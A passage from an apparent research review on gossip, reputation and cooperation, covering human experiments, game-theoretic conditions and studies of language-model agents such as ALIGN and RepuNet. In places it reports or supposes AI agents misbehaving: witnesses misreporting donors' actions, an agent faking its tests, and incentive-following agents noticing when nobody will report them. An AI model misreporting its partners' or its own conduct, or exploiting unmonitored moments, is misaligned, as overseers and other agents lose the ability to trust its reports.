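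Cooperation collapsed because honest senders earned no more than liars, so nothing stopped lying from becoming common. By the end of the runs, the mix of honest and dishonest strategies looked random. Giardini and colleagues conclude that reputation systems can withstand a fixed rate of error but not strategic lying.

In the experiments with people, strategic lies did little harm and random misdelivery did a lot, which seems to be the reverse of what happened in the simulations. But the misdelivery affected half of the messages and everyone knew about it, while the participants who could lie mostly chose not to. They were probably in the habit of being honest and had little time to lose it, whereas the simulated players had no such habit and up to 10,000 generations to change. Gossip can apparently still work with the amount of lying that people do in an hour, but indirect reciprocity alone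 doesn't keep lying that low.

### Asking for a second opinion

A receiver can protect itself by comparing reports. Samu and Takács (2021), in *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation*, tested this with 234 students in Budapest. The students played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. They could then send each other a happy, neutral or sad face about another player. They also rated one another's trustworthiness from 0 to 100. A student earned money if their average rating was higher than that of five assigned rivals and lost money if it was lower. Each point was worth 20 forints under high competition and 2 under low competition, in a game where mutual cooperation paid 1,500.

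Students sent more negative messages about their rivals. In some sessions, receivers could ask another player for a second opinion about the target. This reduced negative messages about rivals when competition was low, but not when it was high.

Cross-checking didn't raise cooperation either. Students cooperated 31% of the time when they could cross-check and 42% of the time in the control sessions. This is weak evidence that cross-checking does harm, because students in the control sessions could use their second message to discuss someone new, and each version ran in only two sessions per level of competition. But students who asked for a second opinion often received one that contradicted the first, and they couldn't know which was right. Even when two reports match, the second adds little if both senders have the same bias or heard the same story.

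More honest gossip might not have stopped cooperation from falling in this game. In every version, students who had cooperated more received more cooperation from others, so their reputations contained real information. Cooperation was 52% when gossip began and still fell to 30% in the last round.

### Relying on friends

Samu and Takács also tested whether a social bond makes gossip more credible. They let receivers reply to the sender with gossip of their own, since friends usually exchange information. Positive messages then raised the target's rating by about 5 points more than in the control sessions, but cooperation did not improve. This result is weak evidence about friendship, because the participants were strangers whose only bond was exchanging emoticons.

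The teams in Peters and Fonseca's experiment provide a better test. Investors in the competing groups rated their bond with teammates at 5.3 out of 7 and their bond with rivals at 2.9. They lied to teammates in 20% of messages, almost exactly as often as investors without teams lied to one another. Rivalry increased lying, but closeness did not reduce it below the usual level. When investors lied to teammates about untrustworthy responders, they exaggerated more often than they misrepresented, as one would expect if they were trying to help the listener.

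A bond between sender and receiver also doesn't protect the target from false gossip. In Wu and colleagues' donation game, a sender who is loyal to the receiver has a reason to slander a generous target.

### Judging the sender's motive

A receiver might also consider why the sender is gossiping. *What Matters Most in Supporting Cooperation* (2023) adds this to Testori and colleagues' simulation. Its 200 agents again either report truthfully or always say that the target defected, but receivers now identify the sender's motive correctly with a fixed probability.

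In one version, each agent has a single reputation, and receivers become more willing to cooperate with senders who seem honest and less willing with those who seem malicious. When gossip is truthful, cooperation rises from about 50% to 100% if receivers judge motives correctly more than half the time, and collapses if they are wrong more than half the time. Negative gossip also destroys cooperation if receivers ever recognise it, because they stop cooperating with the senders, but cooperation settles at about 35% if they always mistake it for honesty.

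The rise to 100% is less impressive than it looks, because receivers reward honest reporting with cooperation even if the sender defects in the game itself. Cooperation therefore increases partly because honest reporting earns goodwill, not only because agents know more about each other.

In the other version, agents track each other's reputation as sources separately from their reputation as partners. A receiver who suspects malice gives the report less weight but remains as willing as before to work with the sender. Cooperation stays near 50% under truthful gossip, however badly receivers judge senders' motives. It also stays near 50% under negative gossip if receivers recognise every malicious sender, because they learn to ignore gossip and rely on their own experience. But cooperation collapses if they mistake malicious senders for honest ones.

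The separation therefore limits the damage from false suspicion, but it doesn't protect receivers who trust a liar. The simulation also doesn't explain how a receiver would recognise a motive, since it sets the success rate in advance. Its agents never change their motives, whereas Peters and Fonseca's investors told the truth to one listener and lied to another.

### Catching the liar

The remaining safeguard is the risk of being found out, which deters lying only if receivers recognise false reports and then treat the senders worse. In *Is It Costly to Deceive?*, Fonseca and Peters had 160 students rate the accuracy of each message twice, before and after dealing with the responder it described.

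Before the encounter, students generally rated true messages as somewhat more accurate than false ones, but they rated false criticism of trustworthy responders as more accurate than true messages about them. After the encounter, they were better at telling true messages from false ones. For example, they rated true messages about untrustworthy responders 34 points higher on a 100-point scale than false praise of them.

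Fonseca and Peters calculate that the second ratings were on the correct side of the midpoint 62% of the time, and call this significantly better than chance. But about 64% of all messages were true, so a student who believed everything would have done just as well. An honest report can also look false, because a responder may treat two investors differently.

False praise is easier to expose than a false accusation, because a receiver who believes the praise invests money and soon learns how the responder behaves. If the receiver believes the accusation, they invest nothing and the responder has no chance to disprove it.

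Senders can also avoid blame by hiding where a story came from. Giardini and colleagues, who ran the experiment on competitive altruism, describe an earlier study in which people read short scenarios. False information was more likely to be presented as something the sender had heard from someone else, especially when the characters were competing for a scarce resource. Attributing a claim to an unnamed source makes the sender less responsible for it and leaves the receiver nobody to check it with.

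Receivers who do catch a liar don't reliably punish the right person. In an online study with imaginary payoffs, 82 people said they would entrust less money to senders who had misled them. Fonseca and Peters got different results when they repeated the test with the students and real money. Each student decided how much of 10 tokens to entrust to the person who had sent the last message. Students entrusted 5.9 tokens to senders who had truthfully described a trustworthy responder and 4.4 to those who had falsely praised an untrustworthy one, but only 2.8 to those who had truthfully described an untrustworthy one.

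The difference between honest warnings and false praise just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and only 22 senders had given false praise. The evidence for a gap between honest good news and honest bad news is much stronger. A witness who expects this reaction has a reason to keep quiet about a cheat, or even to recommend one.

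## When do reports give a selfish agent reason to cooperate?

A selfish agent has reason to help a stranger if its future partners will hear that it helped and treat it better for it. This works only if the agent expects to keep interacting with others and reports distinguish helpers from refusers often enough. The agents also have to mostly agree about who deserves help, and gossip can bring about that agreement. But even perfect reports don't guarantee cooperation, because a group in which nobody helps anybody is also stable.

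### Why a selfish agent refuses

Zhu and colleagues study this question in a repeated donation game. Each agent is a donor in one round and a recipient in the next, never meets the same partner twice, and cares only about its own total payoff. Future payoffs are weighted by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so a payoff in the next round counts γ times as much as the same payoff now, and a payoff in the round after that counts γ² times as much. γ can also represent the chance that there will be another round, which suits AI agents because an owner can retire or rename an agent after any job.

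Zhu and colleagues look for subgame-perfect equilibria, in which, after any possible sequence of events, no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. This requirement rules out threats that an agent would not want to carry out when the time came.

If everyone knows how many rounds there will be, the only such equilibrium is for every donor to refuse in every round. Suppose the game lasts ten rounds. In the tenth, a good reputation can no longer earn a donor any help, so it refuses. Everyone can foresee this, so a donor in the ninth round knows that helping won't earn it any help in the tenth, and it refuses too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round and so on back to the first, even if everybody can see everything.

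Cooperation also fails in a game without a known end if only the donor and the recipient see what the donor does. The two never meet again and nobody else knows what happened, so the donor's future payoffs are the same whether or not it helps, and helping lowers its current payoff by *c*.

### What truthful reports change

Now suppose that everyone can see every act and the game has no known end. All agents help until somebody refuses, and after that nobody ever helps again. A donor who helps pays *c* now, receives *b* in the next round, pays *c* in the round after that, and so on. The total is

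−*c* + γ*b* − γ²*c* + γ³*b* − … = (γ*b* − *c*)/(1 − γ²).

A donor who refuses gets nothing, now or later. Helping is therefore at least as good as refusing if γ ≥ *c*/*b*. If the recipient gains three times what the donor gives up, γ must be at least one third. With *c* = 1, *b* = 3 and Zhu and colleagues' usual γ of 0.99, helping is worth about 99 in total and refusing is worth 0.

Zhu and colleagues then replace the public view with gossip, so that others know only what the recipient broadcasts. If recipients report truthfully and donors act on the reports, cooperation can again be an equilibrium when γ ≥ *c*/*b*. For example, if agent B's partners always reported what it did, B would have reason to run its tests honestly as long as it had at least a one in three chance of needing another partner under the same name.

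However, universal refusal remains an equilibrium for every value of γ. If all donors refuse to help regardless of what they have heard, a single agent that starts helping loses *c* and gains nothing in return. Truthful reports don't help it, because nobody acts on them. Meeting the condition therefore makes sustained cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI agents reach the better equilibrium.

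The incentive to report honestly is also weak in this game. A recipient will never meet the donor again, and others judge the recipient by how it acts as a donor, not by what it reports, so it earns the same whether it tells the truth or lies. Honest reporting is still an equilibrium because no agent gains by lying, but if writing the message took a little effort, or harming a rival brought a small benefit, the recipient would have a reason not to report honestly. Lying spread in Számadó and colleagues' simulation for a similar reason.

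### How accurate do reports have to be?

Zhu and colleagues' threshold assumes that truthful reports always reach everyone. A simplified version of their game can show what happens when reports are sometimes wrong, though this illustration isn't one of their results.

Suppose that a donor in one round is a recipient in the next, and that its next partner helps it only if the latest report about it is good. Let *q* be the chance that a refusal earns a bad report, and *p* the chance that helping does. Errors occur at random, the agent knows both rates, and each new report replaces the old one. The recipient that the donor is now facing has a good report. Over this round and the next, the donor can expect

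- −*c* + γ(1 − *p*)*b* if it helps
- γ(1 − *q*)*b* if it refuses.

Later rounds are the same either way, because the next report wipes out the current one. Subtracting the second amount from the first shows that cooperation pays if

γ(*q* − *p*)*b* ≥ *c*.

With perfect reports, *q* is 1 and *p* is 0, and the condition becomes γ ≥ *c*/*b* again. With *c* = 1, *b* = 3 and γ = 0.99, the difference between *q* and *p* must be at least about 0.34. If 90% of refusals and 10% of helpful acts lead to a bad report, the difference is 0.8, well above that threshold, so a selfish agent has reason to cooperate. If the rates are 50% and 20%, the difference is 0.3, so a selfish agent refuses, even though a bad report is two and a half times as likely after a refusal as after help.

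The incentive to cooperate depends only on the gap between *p* and *q*, so false accusations, which raise *p*, weaken it as much as false praise, which lowers *q*. Silence also lowers *q* if agents treat anyone without a bad report as good. If witnesses report only 40% of refusals and wrongly accuse 10% of helpers, the gap is again 0.3. Because silence weakens the incentive, it is worrying that Fonseca and Peters' students entrusted so little money to people who had given them honest warnings.

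Even when the gap is large enough to make helping worthwhile, helpers may go without help more often than not. This happens if every refusal earns a bad report but so do 60% of helpful acts. The result also depends on errors being random. If an agent's rivals accuse it whatever it does, *p* and *q* are both close to 1 for that agent, and it has no reason to cooperate even if reports about everyone else are very accurate. Longer memories would change the exact threshold, since an agent could then lose several rounds of help over one bad report.

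### Who may refuse whom?

The illustration leaves out recipients with bad reports. The donor is supposed to refuse them, because otherwise a bad report would have no consequences. But if reports record only whether the donor helped, a deserved refusal looks the same as a selfish one, so the same condition as before determines the donor's choice. A selfish donor does best by helping everyone, including known cheats, if γ(*q* − *p*)*b* is greater than *c*, and by helping no one if it is smaller. Either way, it has no reason to treat good and bad recipients differently.

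The classic problem with image scoring, in which donors help those whose scores are good enough, is that it requires agents to refuse those with bad reputations and then harms the reputation of anyone who does so. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021) explains that this makes image scoring unstable.

Zhu and colleagues' proof for gossip has the same problem. In their strategy, donors refuse anyone who has ever been reported for "defect", and recipients truthfully report the bare action. Suppose B has such a report and meets C, whose record is clean. The strategy tells C to refuse B, but B would then report "defect" and everyone would refuse C from then on. C does better by giving up *c* to help B and keeping its record clean, so it has no reason to carry out the punishment. The proof doesn't consider this case.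 The conclusion still holds under a better rule. If a refusal counts as bad only when the recipient was in good standing, and an agent with a bad report can restore its reputation by helping a good recipient, then γ ≥ *c*/*b* is enough after every sequence of events.

Theorists call a rule for judging others, together with a rule for deciding whom to help, a social norm. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, compare four well-known norms, which judge a donor as follows:

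| Norm | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Simple Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |

If everyone agrees on everyone's reputation, only Simple Standing and Stern Judging among these four can keep cooperation stable. Under both, a donor can refuse to help a recipient with a bad reputation and still keep its own good one. A donor who helps such a recipient gets a good reputation under Simple Standing but a bad one under Stern Judging.

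Both norms belong to the "leading eight", which Ohtsuki and Iwasa found by searching every norm of a certain kind. An observer's judgement could depend on what the donor did and on whether the donor and the recipient were good or bad beforehand, which gives eight situations. A donor's decision could depend on the two reputations, which gives four more. Each of these twelve situations has two possible answers, so there are 4,096 norms, and eight of them sustained cooperation and kept out other strategies. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, derived the full set of stable norms for groups with shared reputations. Their result covers several kinds of error and reproduces the leading eight.

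So for a report that "C refused B" to be useful, the receiver also has to know B's reputation at the time, or hear from the sender whether the refusal was justified.

An agent may fail to learn that a norm rewards it for treating good and bad recipients differently. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) placed a single learning agent among agents that followed versions of Simple Standing or Stern Judging. Standard learning algorithms treated everyone alike whenever the task called for discrimination. An algorithm that calculated how each act would change reputations, and through them later payoffs, learned to discriminate and reached 99% of the full-cooperation benchmark. This shows that one agent can learn to fit into a cooperative group whose rules are fixed, but the experiment didn't test whether a group of learners would create such a group.

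### What happens when agents disagree?

The analysis that found the leading eight stable assumed that everyone has the same opinion of each player. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) dropped this assumption. In its model, each player keeps its own list of who is good and who is bad. Players sometimes miss what others do or mistake help for refusal, and they don't exchange information.

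A single mistake can spread. Suppose that all agents use Stern Judging and think well of each other, except that C has misread a log and thinks B is bad. C refuses to help B, as the norm requires. D, who thinks B is good, sees the refusal as unjustified and marks C as bad. Then E helps B, and C marks E as bad for helping an agent it thinks is bad. Several agents now distrust each other, although all of them follow the same norm and B never did anything wrong.

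The norms differ in how well they recover from disagreements. In Schmid's doctoral thesis, *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information* (2021), which includes the study, a group that starts with one disagreement and makes no further mistakes is certain to return to full agreement under only four of the eight norms. Under Stern Judging, one disagreement leads to one further refusal on average. When mistakes keep happening, Stern Judging players end up with essentially random opinions of everybody, including players who always refuse. Some other norms do better but still amplify errors. When Schmid and colleagues simulated one of the leading eight norms with observers who misread 5% of actions, players following that norm considered each other bad 11.6% of the time.

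Hilbe and colleagues also let each norm compete with two simple strategies, always helping and always refusing. Groups of 50 players tended to copy whoever earned most, help was worth five times what the helper gave up, and observers again misread 5% of actions. Players who always refused dominated against four of the eight norms, including Simple Standing and Stern Judging. With a fifth norm, they coexisted with its followers, but nobody cooperated. Two norms survived at moderate levels, and only one, Consistent Standing, took over most of the time. Even where a norm survived, players typically cooperated less than 70% of the time across the settings tested.

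Murase and Hilbe prove that no norm can sustain cooperation among selfish agents if their opinions of one another are statistically independent. Suppose Alice decides whether to help Bob while Charlie watches, and Charlie will judge her by his own opinion of Bob. If opinions are independent, Alice can't infer Charlie's opinion of Bob from her own, so she can't improve her reputation by helping only those she considers good. To Charlie, she seems to help some people and refuse others at random.

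How often others help Alice then depends linearly on how often she helps them. If the line is steep enough, she does best by always helping, and if it is too shallow, by never helping. At the exact boundary, all strategies earn the same, so nothing stops other strategies from entering the group. Image scoring has the same problem, but here it affects every norm. The proof covers only groups with at most two strategies, so some mixture of three or more might still sustain cooperation.

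Forgiveness mostly fails as a remedy. Schmid and colleagues let players occasionally judge as good someone the norm counts as bad. This made matters worse, because one player would forgive a cheat while another did not, and they then disagreed about anyone who dealt with that cheat. Letting players occasionally help a bad recipient worked better, but never led to full cooperation. Finer judgements seem more promising. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, players keep a running score for each other instead of a verdict of good or bad, so an isolated mistake matters less. Three of the leading eight then made up more than 80% of the population over the long run, and a fourth almost 70%. The other four, again including Simple Standing and Stern Judging, still failed.

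### How much gossip restores agreement?

Theorists had often justified the assumption of shared reputations by saying that people gossip until they agree. *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2023) calculates how much gossip this would take. Its players always help, always refuse, or help only those they consider good. Each player judges every other player on one randomly chosen act, and then they gossip in rounds. In each round, every player asks one random other player about each target and replaces its own opinion with the answer. Judging and gossip alternate until reputations settle, and players then gradually switch to strategies that earn more.

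Kawakatsu and colleagues measure the amount of gossip by τ = *T*/*N*, where *T* is the number of gossip rounds in each period and *N* is the number of players. Gossip multiplies the chance that two players disagree about a third by *e*<sup>−τ</sup>, so more gossip reduces disagreement but never eliminates it.

They focus on Stern Judging, which works best when everyone agrees and fails completely without gossip. Let *B* be the ratio *b*/*c*, *m* the chance that an observer misjudges an act, and *s* the chance that a donor who means to help fails to do so. Players who help only good recipients can keep out the other two strategies if two conditions hold. The benefit of help must be large enough even for a group in full agreement:

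*B* > *B*₀ = 1/[(1 − 2*m*)(1 − *s*)].

There must also be enough gossip:

τ > τ* = ln{[2 − *B*/(*B* − 1/(2(1 − *m*)))] × *B*/(*B* − *B*₀)}.

With both error rates at 2%, the value Kawakatsu and colleagues use, *B*₀ is about 1.06. If help is worth three times its cost, τ* is about 0.21, so a group of 100 needs 21 rounds of gossip. If help is worth only one and a half times its cost, the group needs 51 rounds. Higher error rates also increase the number of rounds needed, and some gossip is necessary however valuable help is.

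At *B* = 3, gossip has to reduce disagreement by only about 19% in each period to keep defectors out. But solving the model's equations gives an average reputation of about 60% at that threshold, so players still refuse roughly four in ten requests. Average reputation rises to 90% when τ is 1 and to 96% when everyone agrees. As in Zhu and colleagues' game, a group in which everyone refuses is still stable. Gossip creates a second stable outcome, which the group reaches only if enough players help good recipients at the start.

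Kawakatsu and colleagues also model gossip from a single source. One randomly chosen player serves as the source in each period, and each of the others adopts the source's opinion of a given target with probability *Q*. This has the same effect as gossip between peers if

τ = −ln(1 − *Q*²).

In the example with *B* = 3, *Q* has to be about 0.43. Gossip between peers and gossip from a single source have equivalent effects, but peer gossip takes more talk as the group grows. Because τ is *T*/*N*, a group of 10,000 would need about 2,100 rounds of gossip between peers, whereas a single source would still need players to adopt its opinion only 43% of the time. A large population of agents would therefore reach agreement with far less communication through a shared message board or a common source than through private messages. The broadcasts in Zhu and colleagues' game have this advantage, provided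 that agents interpret them in the same way. However, a common source also spreads its mistakes to everyone.

However, the model measures how much players agree, not how accurate their opinions are. When players copy opinions without error, gossip makes their opinions of a target more uniform without changing how favorable they are on average. Suppose that 20% of players think well of an agent that always refuses. If they gossip for long enough before anyone makes a new observation, there is a 20% chance that everyone will think well of it and an 80% chance that nobody will. An overseer who then questioned ten agents would get ten matching answers, which would be no more reliable than one agent's answer before the gossip began.

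If players sometimes pass on the opposite of what they heard, with no bias towards good or bad, cooperation requires more gossip and a larger benefit. But if the errors are biased towards praise, cooperation requires less gossip than with unbiased errors, and a strong enough bias can work better than perfect transmission. Under Stern Judging, even a strong bias towards blame can help when errors are common, because it brings players to the same opinion faster.

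That result should not reassure anyone about liars, because every player in the model distorts gossip at the same rate and in the same direction, and none chooses whom to praise or blame. Kawakatsu and colleagues note that people may speak more kindly of their own group than of outsiders, and that groups that gossip separately could form different views of the same target. The model also fixes how much players gossip and how accurately they repeat what they hear, so it can't show whether selfish players would keep gossiping or keep doing so accurately.

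## Do AI agents cooperate more when they can gossip?

AI agents cooperate far more when they can gossip, as long as gossip is their only way to learn about each other. If they can also remember how their partners treated them, gossip adds little. Both findings come from experiments with small games and outdated models. In the experiments with language models, every agent in a group runs on the same model.

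### A record without gossip

Agents built on language models can use reputations without talking to each other. Vallinder and Hughes (2025), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran groups of 12 agents through a donation game in which the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. Before deciding how much to give, the donor saw what the recipient had given when it was last a donor, what the agent receiving that gift had given before that, and so on, up to three steps back. After 12 rounds, the richer half of the group survived, and six new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. The game then started again, and this continued for ten generations in all.

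Groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative over the generations, groups running GPT-4o became less cooperative, and groups running Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no clear trend. Claude agents gave more from the start, and the more generous among them were more likely to survive. Runs of the same Claude or Gemini model could also end very differently, which suggests that a few early decisions can determine how a group turns out.

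So a reliable record does not make every model cooperate. In this game, the program supplied the record and agents could not comment on one another. Vallinder and Hughes left open whether communication would help.

### How ALIGN works

Zhu and colleagues removed the record and let the agents talk, in a system called ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network). In every interaction, one agent is the actor, another is the witness who sees the action, and the rest are the audience. In the donation game, the donor is the actor and the recipient is the witness. The audience learns about the donor's choice only from what the recipient broadcasts.

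Each agent is a language model that the program calls with two sets of instructions, one for deciding whether to help (the action module) and one for writing the public message (the gossip module). Both modules get the rules, the agent's own history and the full log of earlier messages. The agent also writes a short reflection on how to do better, which is added to its memory.

A witness has to pick one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and write a message of up to 150 words in that tone. After one refusal, for example, a witness chose criticism and wrote that the donor's "repeated defection, including in this round, undermines trust". Sending a harsh message takes nothing from the witness and nothing directly from the donor, but it works as a threat because it suggests that others may refuse the donor later.

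The instructions describe each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, with its own total payoff as its goal, and never ask it to cooperate. In the gossip version, they tell the donor that the recipient will publish a permanent message that everyone can read. In the version without gossip, they tell the donor that nobody else will see or hear about its choice.

In the main experiment, nine agents play 36 rounds, enough for every pair to meet once. Each agent is a donor four times. A donor who helps loses 1, and the recipient gains 5. The instructions describe the game as endless, with a discount factor γ of 0.99, but the program stops it after the 36th round. Zhu and colleagues tested eight models, which they class as four chat models and four reasoning models, and ran each version with five random seeds.

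### What gossip changed

The table shows how often donors helped. The first four rows are the chat models.

| Model | Endless game, no gossip | Endless game, gossip | Known end, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 0% | 100% | 0% |
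| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |

In the endless game, six of the eight models never helped anyone without gossip, but every model helped at least 60% of the time with it. The change was much smaller among people in Feinberg and colleagues' public goods game, who contributed 29% of their points without gossip and 50% with it. But people start out fairly generous with strangers, whereas these agents had instructions to care only about themselves.

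The results for Gemini and Qwen varied between runs about as much as they possibly could, so most groups must have ended up near full cooperation or near none. The averages therefore don't describe a typical group. The theory in the previous section predicts this split, since both outcomes are stable.

When the agents knew which round would be the last, five models never helped even with gossip, and o4-mini almost never did. This also fits the theory. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick cooperated anyway. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known end, where gossip should not matter in theory, GPT-4o mini cooperated 23% of the time without gossip and 84% with it.

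Zhu and colleagues also used two settings closer to commerce. In one, six sellers choose between high and low quality, and six buyers review them. With DeepSeek's thinking mode, reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11% to 99%, and the share of buyers who paid for a more expensive customised product from 8% to 95%. Reviews increased buyers' earnings with all eight models but sellers' earnings with only four, which isn't surprising because only the buyers wrote reviews.

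The other setting was an investment game in which agents could also respond to how a partner had treated them. Average returns rose with gossip for six of the eight models, though for some of them the results varied too much between runs to be sure of the gain. Kimi K2 agents never invested anything, with or without gossip.

### Do the agents respond to incentives?

An agent might cooperate because it has worked out that a good reputation benefits it, or because talk of praise and criticism makes it behave nicely. To distinguish these explanations, Zhu and colleagues varied γ. When one agent helps another, the helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 5, so cooperation can be an equilibrium only if γ is at least 0.2. They ran the endless game with γ at 0.1, where a selfish agent should refuse to help, and at 0.5, where it has reason to help.

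DeepSeek's thinking mode helped 0% of the time at 0.1, 80% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.99, while o4-mini helped 1%, 97% and 98% of the time. These two models behaved almost exactly as selfish agents should. GPT-4o mini helped every time at both 0.1 and 0.5, so its near-perfect cooperation in the main experiment is not evidence that it understood the incentives.

The agents' written explanations support this. At γ = 0.5, DeepSeek's thinking mode estimated that helping was worth about 2 and refusing about −0.333. The first number matches the formula in the previous section, and the second is what an agent would get if it refused once, went on helping others and never received help again. The model apparently did the calculation that game theorists use to test an equilibrium, although a written justification doesn't prove what produced the decision.

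An earlier study by Piedrahita and colleagues suggested that reasoning makes models less cooperative. Zhu and colleagues argue instead that it makes them more sensitive to incentives, and the comparison between DeepSeek's two modes supports this. With gossip, the thinking mode cooperated less than the ordinary mode at γ = 0.1 (0% against 27%) and more at γ = 0.99 (100% against 94%).

The broader contrast between chat and reasoning models is weaker. With gossip in the endless game, the four chat models averaged 87% and the four reasoning models 85%. Kimi K2, classed as a reasoning model, still helped 52% of the time when γ was 0.1. The claim therefore rests mainly on DeepSeek and o4-mini. If it holds for newer models, it is good news only where honesty is in the agent's interest, because an agent that follows incentives closely will also notice when nobody will report it.

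### Words or a single digit?

Classical models of indirect reciprocity reduce a report to good or bad. To test whether ALIGN's agents need more information than that, Zhu and colleagues let witnesses broadcast only a 1 or a 0. One version of the instructions defined 1 as approval and 0 as a warning, while the other left the digits unexplained.

Averaged over the eight models, donors helped 86% of the time with written gossip, 77% with explained digits and 43% with unexplained ones. The drop with unexplained digits was steepest for o4-mini, which helped 98%, 99% and 20% of the time in the same three conditions. When explaining one refusal, it noted that no convention guaranteed any benefit from a good signal. The witness in that round sent a 0 to mark the refusal, so both agents guessed at a sensible meaning, but the donor couldn't count on others to share it.

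Zhu and colleagues conclude that digits cannot fully replace natural language. This is true when nobody explains the digits, but much less certain when someone does. Four models did better with written gossip than with explained digits, but each difference was about as large as its margin of error or smaller. The other four did equally well or slightly better with explained digits. Words seem to help in this game mostly because every agent already knows what praise and criticism mean.

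This agrees with the theory, in which disagreement between observers ruins cooperation. One digit can describe everything a donor did in this game, because a donor can only help or refuse, but it may not be enough outside the game. For example, agent C couldn't learn from one digit that agent B writes good code but fakes its tests. A digit also can't show whether a refusal was justified.

### An agent that never helps

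Zhu and colleagues tested whether gossip protects a group from exploitation by adding a "greedy" agent that always refused to help and never sent messages. The other agents helped it less the more often it interacted with them. Witnesses mostly described it negatively, and the reasoning models criticised it more harshly than the chat models.

The agents did this without a rule that told them whom to refuse. An ordinary recipient can report a refusal as selfish, but the greedy agent was silent, so refusing it was safe. The test therefore left out the hardest part of punishing it. Zhu and colleagues also ran tests with donors that lied about their own conduct and with attackers that coordinated their reports.

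Some agents misreported what they saw without being asked to. A witness running Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused. A Qwen3 witness condemned a donor who had helped, and advised others to refuse him. Neither had anything obvious to gain, so these may be mistakes rather than lies. Cooperation continued on most models despite the false reports, as expected if the gap between reports about helpers and reports about refusers stayed wide. With *c* = 1, *b* = 5 and γ = 0.99, cooperation in the previous section's illustration requires a gap of only about 0.2.

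### When agents also remember their partners

ALIGN's donation game makes gossip as valuable as it can be, because no two agents meet twice and no agent sees another's choices. RepuNet, the system described in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, gives agents sources of information besides gossip. After each encounter, an agent writes an assessment of its partner and a score from −1 to 1. It also assesses itself, based on how it thinks others see it, and then decides whether to deal with that partner again.

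In RepuNet, an agent that hears gossip updates its assessment of the target. If it has already met the target, it can cut the tie between them, but it can't form a tie with a stranger based on praise alone.

Each experiment had 20 agents running GPT-4o mini. Some had instructions to care about the group and others to care about themselves. They faced three situations:

- In a Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation paid 3 each, mutual defection paid 1 each, and a lone defector got 5 while its partner got nothing.
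- In an energy-saving programme, each agent chose whether to take part, which was inconvenient for the agent but good for everyone.
- In an investment game, a trustee promised a division of the proceeds and could later break the promise.

The system's designers then removed parts of it to see what each contributed. The table gives the share of cooperative choices in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

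| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation but no gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Removing gossip lowered cooperation by 2 to 4 points, about as much as it varied between runs. Removing the stored reputations lowered it by 47 to 72 points. The agents evidently learned most of what they needed from their own encounters, and cooperation was so high without gossip that there was little room for improvement. Testori and colleagues warned about this pattern in experiments with people.

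The third row is harder to interpret. With gossip but no stored reputations, agents cooperated much more in the Prisoner's Dilemma and somewhat more in the other two games, but results varied widely between runs, especially in the investment game. Hearing an assessment may increase cooperation somewhat even if the listener doesn't store a reputation for the target.

Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet relies on agents instructed to be altruistic. This limits what we can learn from the experiment about purely selfish agents, but the instructions don't explain the results, because cooperation still collapsed in the groups without RepuNet, which also had altruists.

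In the energy-saving scenario, about 90% of the gossip was positive. RepuNet's designers contrast this with people, who they say prefer negative gossip. The diary study by Dores Cruz and colleagues found that people reported praise and criticism about equally often, but that is still far less praise than the agents gave. Language models may be reluctant to criticise, or most agents may have deserved praise, since 85% took part in the programme. The designers didn't check how agents described those who stayed out, which an overseer would want to know.

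### How far should gossip travel?

The agents in *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) start with no strategy and learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. They are not language models. (This is a different Wu from the one who compared gossip with punishment.) Each agent rates others from −1 to 1 based on what it sees, then averages its ratings with those of all agents within a set radius. A radius of zero means no gossip, and an infinite radius means that all agents share their ratings with each other.

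Wu adds an agent's reputation, which is the average of what all others recently thought of it, directly to its reward:

reward = payoff in the game + β × reputation,

with β set to 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma version, 15 agents split into random tables of five in each of 1,000 rounds. Agents without reputations learned to defect. Those with reputations cooperated in about 95% of rounds, and the radius made almost no difference.

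The added reward explains much of this. Without it, defecting earns an agent 1 point more per round than cooperating, whatever the others at its table do. Among cooperators, a steady defector's reputation approaches −1 and a steady cooperator's approaches 1, a difference of 2 points per round. Cooperating therefore earns more even if no agent treats another differently because of its reputation, which is closer to a bonus for good behaviour than to indirect reciprocity. The Prisoner's Dilemma results also don't include a version with reputation but no gossip, so we can't tell from them what gossip added.

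The second game, Harvest, does include that version. Ten agents move around a grid and collect apples, which grow back faster where more apples remain and not at all where none are left. Each agent does best by collecting quickly, but if they all do, the apples stop growing back. An agent can also fire a beam that temporarily removes another from the game.

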